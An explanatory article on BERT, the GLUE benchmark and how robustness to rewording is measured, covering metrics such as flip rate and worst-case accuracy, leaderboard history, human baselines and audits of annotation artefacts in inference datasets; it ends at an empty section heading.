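# BERT, GLUE and rewording: whether NLP benchmark scores measure robustness and generalisation

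## What BERT and GLUE are, and how robustness to rewording is measured

BERT is a language model that Google released in October 2018. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is a set of nine English language tasks from the same year, with one averaged score and a public leaderboard. Research groups came to measure progress in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, usually by training BERT or a successor further on each GLUE task and reporting the score.

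A high score means that the model answered correctly on most of a fixed list of test sentences. It doesn't show whether the model would give the same answers if the sentences were reworded, or whether it would change an answer if a small edit reversed a sentence's meaning.

### How BERT learns

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses text without human labels, about 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia and 800 million words of books. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000) and picks 15% of them at random for the model to predict. In the paper's example, "my dog is hairy", the token picked is "hairy". The software replaces it with a blank marker 80% of the time, replaces it with a random word 10% of the time (giving "my dog is apple", for example), and leaves it unchanged the other 10%.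 The model then assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, and training adjusts its weights to make "hairy" more probable. The random and unchanged cases help prepare the model for the later tasks, where the blank marker never appears.

BERT is a Transformer encoder, a stack of layers that each recompute every token's vector from the vectors of the tokens on both sides. OpenAI's GPT, the closest earlier model, used only the words to the left. BERT's training blanks out the words it must predict, because otherwise the model could get information about each word from its neighbours' vectors. The smaller BERT has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and the larger has 24 layers and 340 million.

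In a second pretraining exercise, the model gets two passages and has to tell whether the second followed the first in the source or was chosen at random. It learns to do this correctly 97% to 98% of the time. This exercise mattered less than the two-sided context. When Devlin and colleagues dropped it, accuracy on GLUE's news-paraphrase task went from 86.7% to 86.5%. When they also restricted the model to left-hand context, accuracy fell to 77.5%.

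The second stage is fine-tuning, in which the pretrained model trains further on the labelled examples of one task. Every input begins with a special classification marker, and the top layer produces a vector $C$ for that marker, of length $H$ (768 in the smaller BERT). Fine-tuning adds one new matrix $W$, with a row for each of the $K$ possible labels, and the label probabilities are

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T}),$$

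where softmax turns $K$ scores into $K$ probabilities that sum to one. For a task with three labels that makes 2,304 new weights on top of 110 million old ones. All of them move during fine-tuning, though, so the result is a separate model for each task. The process is cheap: three passes over the training data for each GLUE task, and at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. On small datasets the larger BERT sometimes trained badly, and Devlin and colleagues ran several restarts and kept the one that did best on held-out development data.

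*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still presents this recipe as the template for fast classifiers. It also repeats a reservation from Behrendt and colleagues that the single vector $C$ is a bottleneck, because it drops useful information held in other tokens and middle layers.

### What a GLUE item looks like

A GLUE item is a sentence or a pair of sentences with a label. The *GLUE* dataset card from Hugging Face, a company that hosts machine-learning data, gives a training example for each task. The sentiment task uses phrases from film reviews, and its example is "hide new secretions from the parental units", labelled negative.

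In the news-paraphrase task, the model has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence is "Amrozi accused his brother, whom he called 'the witness', of deliberately distorting his evidence." The second moves the nickname to the front ("Referring to him as only 'the witness'") but keeps the accusation, and the pair is labelled equivalent.

Natural language inference (NLI) also uses pairs, a premise and a hypothesis. The model has to classify the premise as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither, which is labelled neutral. The card's premise is "Conceptually cream skimming has two basic dimensions - product and geography." The hypothesis is "Product and geography are what make cream skimming work". The label is neutral because cream skimming could have these two dimensions without them being what makes it work.

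That last item comes from MNLI, the largest inference dataset in GLUE. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built it by showing crowdworkers a premise and asking for three hypotheses, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. Four more people then labelled each development and test pair, and the majority of the five labels became the official one. All five agreed on only 58.2% of pairs, although 88.7% of individual labels matched the majority. Models are therefore sometimes scored against labels that people disagreed about, and the same uncertainty affects any claim that a reworded item keeps its original answer.

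### New data from the same source, and from elsewhere

Most test scores are in-distribution, meaning that the test items come from the same process as the training items, while out-of-distribution items come from a different process. MNLI includes a version of this contrast. Its premises come from ten kinds of text, but its training set contains only five of them (fiction, government documents, *Slate* articles, telephone calls and travel guides). The "matched" test set uses those five, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five, which include fundraising letters and face-to-face conversation.

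The change of genre barely lowered scores. In tests by Williams and colleagues, ESIM, a strong inference model from before BERT, scored 72.3% on the matched set and 72.1% on the mismatched set. The larger BERT later scored 86.7% and 85.9%. But ESIM trained on MNLI scored only 60.7% on SNLI, an older inference dataset with image captions as premises, compared with 86.7% when it was trained on SNLI itself. "Out-of-distribution" can therefore describe anything from a trivial shift to a severe one, and a claim that a model generalises means little unless it specifies the shift.

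Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, put all of this under one definition. If a model $f$ learned from a distribution $D$, its robustness is its accuracy on some other distribution $D'$:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr_{(x',y')\sim D'}\left[f(x')=y'\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a test input and $y'$ is its correct label. The new distribution can arise naturally, as with MNLI's unseen genres, or people can create it by editing existing items. Robustness to one kind of change is weak evidence of robustness to the other. According to the same survey, Taori and colleagues found that in image recognition, robustness to artificial changes gave models little or no robustness to natural ones.

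### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change it

A semantic perturbation is a controlled edit to a test item, defined by its effect on the item's meaning. An example of a test item comes from RTE, one of GLUE's smaller inference tasks. Its premise is "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet." and its hypothesis is "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq." The correct label is "not entailment".

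Changing the premise to "Nobody has yet found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq" is a meaning-preserving edit. The correct answer stays the same, and so does a robust model's answer. Deleting "No" and "Yet" from the original premise is a label-changing edit. The premise then means the same as the hypothesis, so the correct label becomes "entailment", and a model that keeps its old answer is wrong.

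A model that ignores word order and small words like "no" will give the same answer under many rewordings, but also when an edit reverses the meaning. Testing only edits that preserve meaning can therefore make such a model look robust. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) included a small diagnostic set that helps test whether models notice changes in meaning. Its roughly 1,100 inference examples were made by minimal edits, so the two sentences in each pair have similar wording. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying", but not the reverse.

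An edit can also change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. Wang, Wang and Yang give the example of adding a distracting sentence to a passage, which adds to the meaning but leaves the answer to the question the same. Other edits are intended to be harmless but may make the text nonsensical or change its correct label. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) treats a few typos as safe to generate automatically, because people can read through them, but calls for checks on whether other perturbed items still make sense and keep their original label. These checks were slow, taking about a minute each on average. Without them, a fall in accuracy may come from test items that no longer make sense or are now mislabelled.

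### Typical rewordings and the worst one

Most sentences have many possible rewordings, so a robustness figure depends on which of them the tester uses. Write $R_i$ for a set of valid meaning-preserving rewordings of item $i$, $y_i$ for its correct label, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With $n$ items,

$$\text{average-case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{x'\in R_i}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i], \qquad \text{worst-case} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_{x'\in R_i}\mathbf{1}[f(x')=y_i].$$

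Average-case accuracy measures how often the model is right on a typical rewording. Worst-case accuracy counts an item as correct only if the model is right on every rewording in the set.

Average-case and worst-case accuracy can differ widely. If a model is tested on 100 items with ten rewordings each and gets 950 of the 1,000 right, its average-case accuracy is 95%. Its worst-case accuracy is also 95% if all 50 errors fall on the same five items, but only 50% if they fall on 50 different items. Which measure matters depends on who does the rewording. A customer writes a complaint once, whereas a spammer can try wordings until one gets through the filter.

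Nobody can list every valid rewording of a text, so worst-case studies search for rewordings that make the model fail. The model looks more robust than it is if the search misses some of these, and less robust if the search includes invalid rewordings. The result therefore depends heavily on how the search decides that two texts are close. *The King is Naked* (2021) objects to the common choice, which is to require the same answer for all words whose vectors lie near the original word's vector. Vector distance is a poor guide to meaning, because even words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and so often have nearby vectors. The paper proposes testing with changes generated by linguistic rules, and reports that models robust in the vector sense fail on complex linguistic phenomena.

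### The accuracy gap and the flip rate

Suppose now that each item has one rewording with the same correct answer. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the model is right on the original of item $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c'_i$ be the same for the rewording. With accuracy $a$ on the originals and $b$ on the rewordings,

$$\text{accuracy gap} = a-b, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |c_i-c'_i|.$$

The flip rate is the share of items that the model gets right in one version and wrong in the other. Rewording can turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The flip rate counts both kinds of change, which offset each other in the gap.

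Two models, A and B, each score 85 out of 100 on the originals and 83 on the rewordings. The last row of the table shows the most unstable model that could produce the same two scores.

| | Right on both | Lost | Gained | Wrong on both | Gap (points) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 83 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2% |
| Model B | 75 | 10 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 18% |
| Most unstable case | 68 | 17 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 32% |

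A paper that reported only accuracies would show A and B as equally robust, even though rewording changes whether B answers correctly on nearly one item in five.

The limits on the flip rate follow from one unknown, the share $p$ of items that the model gets right in both versions. Losses are $a-p$ and gains are $b-p$, so

$$\text{flip rate} = a+b-2p.$$

The overlap $p$ cannot exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$, and putting that value in gives a minimum of $|a-b|$. Nor can $p$ fall below zero, or below $a+b-1$, since two sets that cover 85% and 83% of the same items must share at least 68%. Hence

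$$|a-b| \;\le\; \text{flip rate} \;\le\; \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b),$$

which for these scores gives 2% to 32%. If success on the rewording had no connection at all with success on the original, the expected flip rate would be $a(1-b)+b(1-a)$, or about 27%. Model B is closer to that figure than to Model A.

High accuracy on both versions therefore limits how many items can flip. A model with 95% accuracy on each can flip on at most 10% of items, while a model with 60% on each can flip on up to 80%. If the more accurate of two models flips less, this limit may explain part of the difference.

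*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) measures how often models change their answers to multiple-choice questions when the options are reordered. This flip rate does not depend on which answer is correct, but accuracy still caps it. To test whether accurate models really flip less, the study measured accuracy on one fifth of the items and the flip rate on the other four fifths. The link was about as close as when both came from the same items. This rules out an effect of using the same items twice, but it does not remove the cap, because accuracy on a balanced fifth of the items will be close to accuracy on the rest. For questions with two options, where the cap applies almost everywhere, the study acknowledges that the cap alone could produce the association. Comparing models of similar accuracy is a safer way to look for differences in stability.

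A second caution from the same study applies to models that do not always give the same answer to the same input. The study compared how often answers changed when the options were reordered with how often they changed when the identical question was repeated. Reordering changed answers more often than repetition by a margin clearly above zero for only one model in that comparison, gpt-6-luna. A fine-tuned BERT classifier gives the same answer to the same input in normal use, but some of a chatbot's answers would change without any rewording.

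### More than two answers, and answers that ought to change

With three or more possible answers, a model can also change from one wrong answer to another. Suppose the correct label is "entailment", and the model answers "neutral" on the original and "contradiction" on the rewording. The flip rate doesn't count this change because both answers are wrong, even though the answer depended on the wording. Among GLUE's classification tasks, this can happen only in MNLI, because the others have two labels.

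*Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment in which a user challenges a chatbot's answer and the chatbot answers again, counts any change of answer as a flip, including a change from one wrong answer to another. It reports the rate separately for answers that were right at first and answers that were wrong. By that definition, Model A could have changed its answer on 2% to 17% of items, and Model B on 18% to 25%, depending on how often they gave two different wrong answers to the same item. Two studies that report a "flip rate" may therefore have counted different things.

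Label-changing edits need a different score, because the model's answer should change. *VisualFLIP* (2026), a test with pairs of images that carries over directly to pairs of sentences, uses two such scores. Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model is right on both versions. Collapse rate is the share of pairs with at least one correct answer in which the model gives both versions the same answer. On a task with two labels, a model that never reacts to the edit gets one item right in every pair, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, its pair accuracy is zero and its collapse rate is 100%.

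## How GLUE and BERT became the standard test

GLUE's headline score averages results on unedited items and uses none of these measures of stability, although robustness was one of the stated reasons for building the benchmark. Wang, Singh and colleagues opened their paper by calling the human ability to understand language "general, flexible, and robust". They wrote that most models of the time were built for a single task and struggled with text from unfamiliar domains.

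GLUE's designers tried to encourage systems that generalise, mainly by including tasks with little training data. A model trained from scratch may learn a task from 393,000 examples, but can hardly learn one from 634. They expected such models to score lower than models that already had knowledge from other tasks or from pretraining. This design rewards transferring knowledge between tasks, but it does much less to reward handling new wording within a task, because most of the test sets come from the same distribution as the training data.

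### Why GLUE was easy to adopt

Wang, Singh and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets that researchers already treated as difficult and interesting. Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, said in a 2019 talk, *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, that the intended users included researchers from outside the field. He said these researchers increasingly tried new techniques on language tasks but did not always pick significant open problems.

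GLUE also accepts any model that can read a sentence or a pair of sentences and return a label or a number. SentEval, an earlier collection of tasks, accepted only models that turn each sentence into a vector separately, which ruled out models that compare two sentences word by word, as BERT does.

To enter the leaderboard, a team ran its model on the test sentences and uploaded the model's answers. The website returned a score for each task and an average. The test labels for four datasets (CoLA, QQP, MNLI and WNLI) had never been public. A limit of two submissions a day made it harder to tune a model to the test set by trial and error.

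| Task | What the model decides | Training examples | Test examples | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is the sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | 1,000 | Matthews correlation |
| SST-2 | Is the film review positive? | 67,000 | 1,800 | Accuracy |
| MRPC | Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 1,700 | Accuracy, F1 |
| STS-B | How similar are two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | 1,400 | Pearson, Spearman correlation |
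| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 364,000 | 391,000 | Accuracy, F1 |
| MNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral? | 393,000 | 20,000 | Accuracy (matched, mismatched) |
| QNLI | Does a Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | 5,400 | Accuracy |
| RTE | Entailment or not? | 2,500 | 3,000 | Accuracy |
| WNLI | Does the pronoun refer to this noun? | 634 | 146 | Accuracy |

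Accuracy can flatter a model when one label is much more common than the other, so three tasks use further metrics. F1, for the two paraphrase tasks, is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the pairs that the model marks as paraphrases really are, and how many of the real paraphrases it finds. The Matthews correlation, for CoLA, is

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

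where $TP$ and $TN$ count the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that the model labels correctly, $FP$ counts ungrammatical sentences that it accepts, and $FN$ counts grammatical ones that it rejects. The result runs from −1 to 1, and uninformed guessing scores 0.

### How the average weights the tasks

Where a task has two metrics, GLUE averages them to get one task score $s_t$. The overall score is then

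$$\text{GLUE score}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=1}^{9}s_t .$$

Every task counts for one ninth of the GLUE score, whatever its size. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) kept this rule in SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, because they had no fair criterion for weighting tasks differently. One more correct answer on WNLI raises the GLUE score by $100/(9\times146)$, or about 0.076 points, compared with about 0.0006 points on MNLI. One WNLI item therefore carries as much weight as 137 MNLI items.

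Some sentences appear in both WNLI's training set and its development set (the labelled items for checking a model before submission), but with opposite labels. A model that memorised the training data could therefore do far worse than guessing, and two of the launch baselines got only 9.9% of the development items right. On the test set, no baseline beat the 65.1% that comes from always giving the more common answer, so Wang, Singh and colleagues entered that answer for all of them. This contributed 7.2 points to each baseline's overall GLUE score at launch.

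Text from unfamiliar sources counts for less in the GLUE score. MNLI's mismatched set, which covers five genres absent from the training data, makes up half of the MNLI score, or one eighteenth of the total. A model whose accuracy fell by 10 points on those genres would lose about 0.6 points overall. CoLA's test set also includes sentences from outside the training domain, but GLUE reports one figure for the whole set, so a drop on those sentences would not show separately.

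### The diagnostic set

GLUE's diagnostic set is the part of the benchmark that comes closest to testing robustness, but it doesn't count towards the score. Wang, Singh and colleagues took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers, and edited each one to make a pair of sentences that shows a chosen phenomenon, such as double negation or the scope of "all". They labelled each pair in both directions, so it counts as two examples. Leaderboard entrants had to run their MNLI model on these examples.

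Bowman's talk gave the example that "I ate pizza with olives" entails "I ate olives", but "I ate pizza with some friends" does not entail "I ate some friends". The two pizza sentences have almost the same form, so a model has to distinguish the two meanings of "with" to judge both correctly.

The metric is $R_3$, a three-label version of the Matthews correlation. Six NLP researchers labelled a sample of 100 examples and averaged 0.80, while the best baseline at launch scored 0.28. By July 2019 the leading models had reached only 0.42, according to Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, and on some phenomena they did no better than chance.

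Wang, Singh and colleagues did not expect such figures to reflect overall performance or generalisation in applications, because they had picked the examples by hand and inference has no natural distribution of inputs to sample from. They recommended using the set to compare models with each other, but not to compare one category of phenomena with another. A score of 0.42 is good evidence that a model mishandles some constructions, but it can't show how often those constructions would cause errors in practice.

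### From 70 to 88 in little more than a year

The weakest launch baseline averaged the vectors of the words in a sentence, ignoring their order, and still scored 58.9. The strongest, at 70.0, used ELMo, an earlier pretraining method that gives each word a vector depending on its context. OpenAI's GPT then reached 72.8, and in October 2018 the larger BERT model reached 80.5.

Devlin and colleagues made the smaller BERT the same size as GPT so that the two could be compared directly. They left out WNLI, which they considered problematic. Across the remaining tasks, the smaller BERT averaged 79.6, GPT 75.1 and the larger BERT 82.1. The larger BERT's lead over GPT was greatest on small datasets: 14.1 points on RTE and 15.1 on CoLA, but only 4.6 on MNLI's matched set. This fits the expectation that models with knowledge from elsewhere would do comparatively well when data was scarce.

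By May 2019 MT-DNN, a variant of BERT fine-tuned on several tasks together, had reached 83.9, and it was unclear how much room for improvement was left. To find out, Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated a human score in *Human vs. Muppet*. They gave crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice examples per task, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 65% of those right. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for WNLI), and their majority answers scored 87.1.

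Models passed it within weeks. *XLNet* (2019) introduced a model that learns to predict words in varying orders instead of filling in blanks, and the model had scored 88.4 by early July. *RoBERTa* (2019) followed on 25 July with 88.5. It kept BERT's architecture and blank-filling training task but used about ten times as much text and larger batches.

The table separates WNLI from the rest. The last column follows from the two before it.

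| | Date | GLUE score | WNLI | Average of the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best launch baseline | 2018 | 70.0 | 65.1 | 70.6 |
| BERT (larger) | October 2018 | 80.5 | 65.1 | 82.4 |
| MT-DNN | May 2019 | 83.9 | 65.1 | 86.2 |
| Crowdworkers | May 2019 | 87.1 | 95.9 | 86.0 |
| XLNet | July 2019 | 88.4 | 90.4 | 88.2 |
| RoBERTa | July 2019 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 88.4 |

The date when models "surpassed humans" on GLUE depended on WNLI's 146 test items. On the other eight tasks, MT-DNN already scored about as high as the crowdworkers in May. But if XLNet had still been guessing on WNLI in July, its GLUE score would have been 85.6, below the human score.

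Methods designed for WNLI raised scores on it. For *RoBERTa*'s entry, software extracted other nouns from each sentence, and the model learned to score the correct referent above them. Like other recent submissions, the entry also treated QNLI as a ranking task. The model compared candidate answers with one another and picked one, rather than judging each question and sentence separately. *RoBERTa* acknowledges that this makes the task much simpler. The entry also combined five to seven models per task. The leaderboard was therefore ranking whole entries, and readers could not treat the difference between two scores as the difference between two pretrained models.

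When trained with BERT's data and settings, XLNet scored 88.4% on MNLI's development set, compared with 87.3% for the best of three BERT variants. RoBERTa scored 89.0% when trained on about as much text as BERT, and 90.2% with more text and longer training. Much of the progress after BERT therefore came from more intensive training of the same kind of model.

### What the human score measured

Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative, and the results on Quora question pairs show why. Crowdworkers got 80.4% right after seeing 20 examples, while BERT got 89.3% after training on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman struggled to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. Learning the labellers' conventions probably accounts for a good deal of BERT's lead.

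On only the items where all five workers agreed, the human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, widening the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. Ambiguous labels may have hidden part of the human advantage. But selecting items by human agreement also tends to favour the humans, so the larger gap is not a neutral estimate either.

They also limited BERT's training data to at most 500 examples per task, which lowered its GLUE score from 80.5 to 68.5 and its accuracy on MNLI's matched set from 86.7% to 61.8%. BERT's near-human scores depended on a large labelled dataset in the same format as the test.

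A human baseline of this kind also measures the majority vote of several people rather than one person's accuracy. *SuperGLUE* used majority votes too, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that such baselines are unreliable. For some of the tasks, the human score came from five workers' votes on 100 test items. Sampling error alone gives a score of 90% on 100 items a 95% margin of about six points either way, so a model that leads by one or two points has not clearly beaten the people in the sample, let alone people in general.

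### SuperGLUE

Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded in 2019 that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress, although its larger goals remained far off. To replace it, they publicly called for tasks and received about 30 proposals. They tested the plausible ones on both BERT and people, and dropped those that were too easy for BERT or that people could not do without extensive training.

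SuperGLUE has eight tasks. It keeps RTE and a reformatted version of WNLI's pronoun problem from GLUE. It adds questions about whole paragraphs, questions about cause and effect, and a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Nearly half the tasks have fewer than 1,000 training examples. The new rules forbid systems from sharing information between test items.

BERT scored 69.0 on SuperGLUE, or 71.5 with extra training on related datasets, and people scored 89.8. The gap of about 20 points partly reflects how the tasks were chosen, since those that BERT did well on were less likely to be included. The gap still closed quickly. In the 2020 version of his talk, Bowman said that pretrained models outperformed non-expert humans on nearly all established tests of language understanding, yet still failed often and "sometimes in bizarre ways". He doubted that anyone could soon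 build another benchmark in GLUE's style.

He also suggested that disagreement among labellers might be making models look better than they were. A model trained on many thousands of labels may predict the most common human answer better than any one person does. When the answer is a matter of opinion, this raises the model's score without showing that it reads more accurately.

### Why robustness researchers chose the same pair

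*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) argues that GLUE had become a general marker of progress for the field. A researcher who found that a high-scoring model failed on reworded sentences was therefore challenging a well-known score.

BERT was the convenient model for such work. Devlin and colleagues had released their code and the pretrained weights, and anyone with a single graphics processor could reproduce their fine-tuning results in a few hours. Nangia and Bowman said they used BERT in the experiments with less data because it was available. Researchers could also use the published settings and scores to confirm that a copy of BERT performed as expected, and then attribute any fall in accuracy to the edited items. A study of rewording needs the correct answers, which are hidden for GLUE's test sets but public for its development sets.

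Using one model repeatedly also lets researchers compare test methods, since differences in the results then come from the methods. Bowman described a study by Warstadt and colleagues that tested in three ways whether BERT knows where words like "any" can occur. For example, "I see kids who are not eating any cookies" is fine, but "I see any kids who are not eating cookies" is not. After training on such sentences, BERT's knowledge looked perfect when it had to rate the good sentence above the bad one, but partial when it had to label both correctly. Without that training, it did better than chance but not especially well.

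### The objection to testing BERT for so long

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that this habit was distorting the field's view of its systems. He randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a major 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median lag between a model's release and the paper analysing it was nearly three years, compared with two years at a second conference later that year.

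He accepted that careful analysis takes time and that older models make it easier to reproduce earlier findings. But he objected that readers surveying the literature see the successes of the newest systems next to the failures of much older ones, and may decide that the successes are not credible. His example was the pronoun task in SuperGLUE, where BERT scored slightly below chance and DeBERTa, a 2020 model with a very similar design, reached 96%. Code written to analyse BERT would usually have run unchanged on such successors.

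A second case concerns robustness directly. In 2017 Jia and Liang automatically added misleading material to the passages of SQuAD, a reading test, and showed that leading systems failed. Bowman found papers citing this result years later as a fact about current models. Meanwhile the scores had changed considerably, as figures that he took from Zhou and colleagues show:

| Model | Year | Original questions (F1) | Harder altered set (F1) | Gap |
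|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 42 |
| BERT (smaller) | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| XLNet (smaller) | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 20 |

The gap in the table roughly halved after pretraining arrived, which supports Bowman's point that older models' failures are a poor guide to how badly newer ones fail. But even the 2019 model lost 20 points, so the table doesn't show that the weakness had gone.

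He proposed that anyone describing a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model. Those questions matter when reading much of the research on rewording, because so many of its results concern BERT.

Some of those results are still directly useful. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* was recommending BERT's recipe for fast classifiers in 2026, so it is reasonable for someone running such a classifier to check it for weaknesses found in BERT. GLUE can no longer rank the strongest models, because top scores had left little room for improvement by mid-2019, but it still provides a common scale for comparing new encoders with BERT.

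## Audits of the datasets: how much of the score needs no understanding

Researchers can audit a benchmark by removing information the task should require and testing a model on the rest. If the score stays high, part of it did not depend on the missing information. Natural language inference suits this audit because its labels describe the relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" has no correct label without a premise.

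### Guessing the label from the hypothesis

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) removed the premises from SNLI and MNLI and trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, to predict each label from the hypothesis alone. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) did the same with a neural network on ten inference datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) repeated the audit with BERT. The majority baseline in the table is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

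| Accuracy without the premise (%) | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0 | 53.9 |
| Neural network (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0 | 55.5 |
| BERT, smaller (Elazar and colleagues) | – | 56.6 |
| BERT, larger (Elazar and colleagues) | – | 57.1 |

On MNLI, a BERT model given only the hypothesis scored 21 points above the majority baseline. In the same experiments, the smaller BERT scored 83.5% with both sentences, 48 points above the baseline. Without the premise, BERT beats fastText by only about three points, so most of the cue must lie in simple word choice.

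Other GLUE tasks vary in how well a model can score from only part of the input. On Quora question pairs, the smaller BERT scored 77.9% from the first question alone, against a majority baseline of 63.2%. On RTE, it beat the baseline by about three points using only the first sentence.

Some of this predictability comes from general knowledge rather than flaws in the data. In one of Poliak and colleagues' ten datasets, the hypotheses attribute properties to the participants in an event. The classifier without premises scored 86.6% on this dataset, higher than the best published result with premises (80.6%). But some of the hypotheses can be judged without a premise. "Experts were sentient" is almost certainly true, and "The campaign was sentient" is false. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this use of general knowledge from quirks of the dataset, but a hypothesis-only score includes both.

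### How crowdworkers create the cue

Gururangan and colleagues call the quirks annotation artefacts and trace them to the way people write hypotheses on demand. One SNLI worker saw the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the worker made the details vaguer ("There are at least three people on a loading dock"). For the neutral hypothesis, the worker added a motive ("to help provide for her family"), and for the contradiction, the word "not". Each answer is sensible, but workers who repeat these tricks over thousands of captions make the label predictable.

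Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word $w$ points to a label $l$ with

$$p(l\mid w)=\frac{\text{count}(w,l)}{\text{count}(w)},$$

the share of the word's occurrences that come with that label. In their SNLI count, all 52 uses of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 uses of "sleeping". Saying that someone is asleep contradicts almost any caption about an activity. "Cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

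Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, because adding an unsupported detail makes a sentence longer. The instructions to annotators may have encouraged some of these habits. For a sentence about two running dogs, the entailment example mentioned "animals outdoors", and the neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

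Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so a classifier has to combine many small cues. Deleting the examples that contain a cue doesn't necessarily help. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if someone removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would appear mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and become a cue for those labels instead. Writing the examples carefully can avoid the problem. When Wang, Singh and colleagues tested two hypothesis-only classifiers on GLUE's diagnostic set, the classifiers scored only 32.7% and 36.4%.

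Gururangan and colleagues tested how much existing models relied on artefacts by splitting each test set into "easy" items, which fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" items, which it had not. DIIN, a strong model from before BERT, scored 87.6% on MNLI's easy matched items and 64.1% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The split alone can't establish that, because the easy items may also be easier for someone who reads both sentences. DIIN also used more than fastText's cues, since it scored well above zero on the hard items, where fastText scores zero by construction.

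### An argument task and its mirror image

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a more extreme case in a task outside GLUE. Each item gives a claim, a reason and two possible unstated assumptions, called warrants. The model must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

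The larger BERT reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Its median was 71%, and five runs failed to train at all. Niven and Kao doubted that a model could do so well without knowing what a search engine or a monopoly is, and looked for cues in the wording of the warrants. For a word $k$, let $\alpha_k$ be the number of items in which exactly one of the two warrants contains it, and $n$ the total number of items. Then

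$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\alpha_k}{n},\qquad \text{productivity}=\frac{\text{items where the warrant with } k \text{ is correct}}{\alpha_k}.$$

The strongest single cue was "not", with a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. Choosing the warrant with "not" and guessing on the other items would score about 57%. On the test set alone, the productivity was only 52%, so the word was nearly useless there. BERT must have combined "not" with other cues, because it still reached 71% when trained on the warrants alone, without the claim or reason.

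Adding the reason raised this best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Niven and Kao add these gains to the 71% and conclude that cues explain the whole 77%. That sum is unreliable because the gains may overlap and each figure is the best of several runs. The median fell when the model also received the reason.

Their mirrored test set is much better evidence. They added a copy of every item with the claim negated, so that the other warrant became correct. If the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A model that uses only the warrants will choose the same one both times and get one of the two items right. BERT, still trained on unmirrored arguments, averaged 50% and never exceeded 53%.

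Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". The result supports that conclusion for BERT trained on this dataset of 1,210 examples. It doesn't show that BERT's GLUE scores also reflect no understanding, because the GLUE tasks have different cues and some have hundreds of times as much training data.

### Deleting nouns and shuffling words

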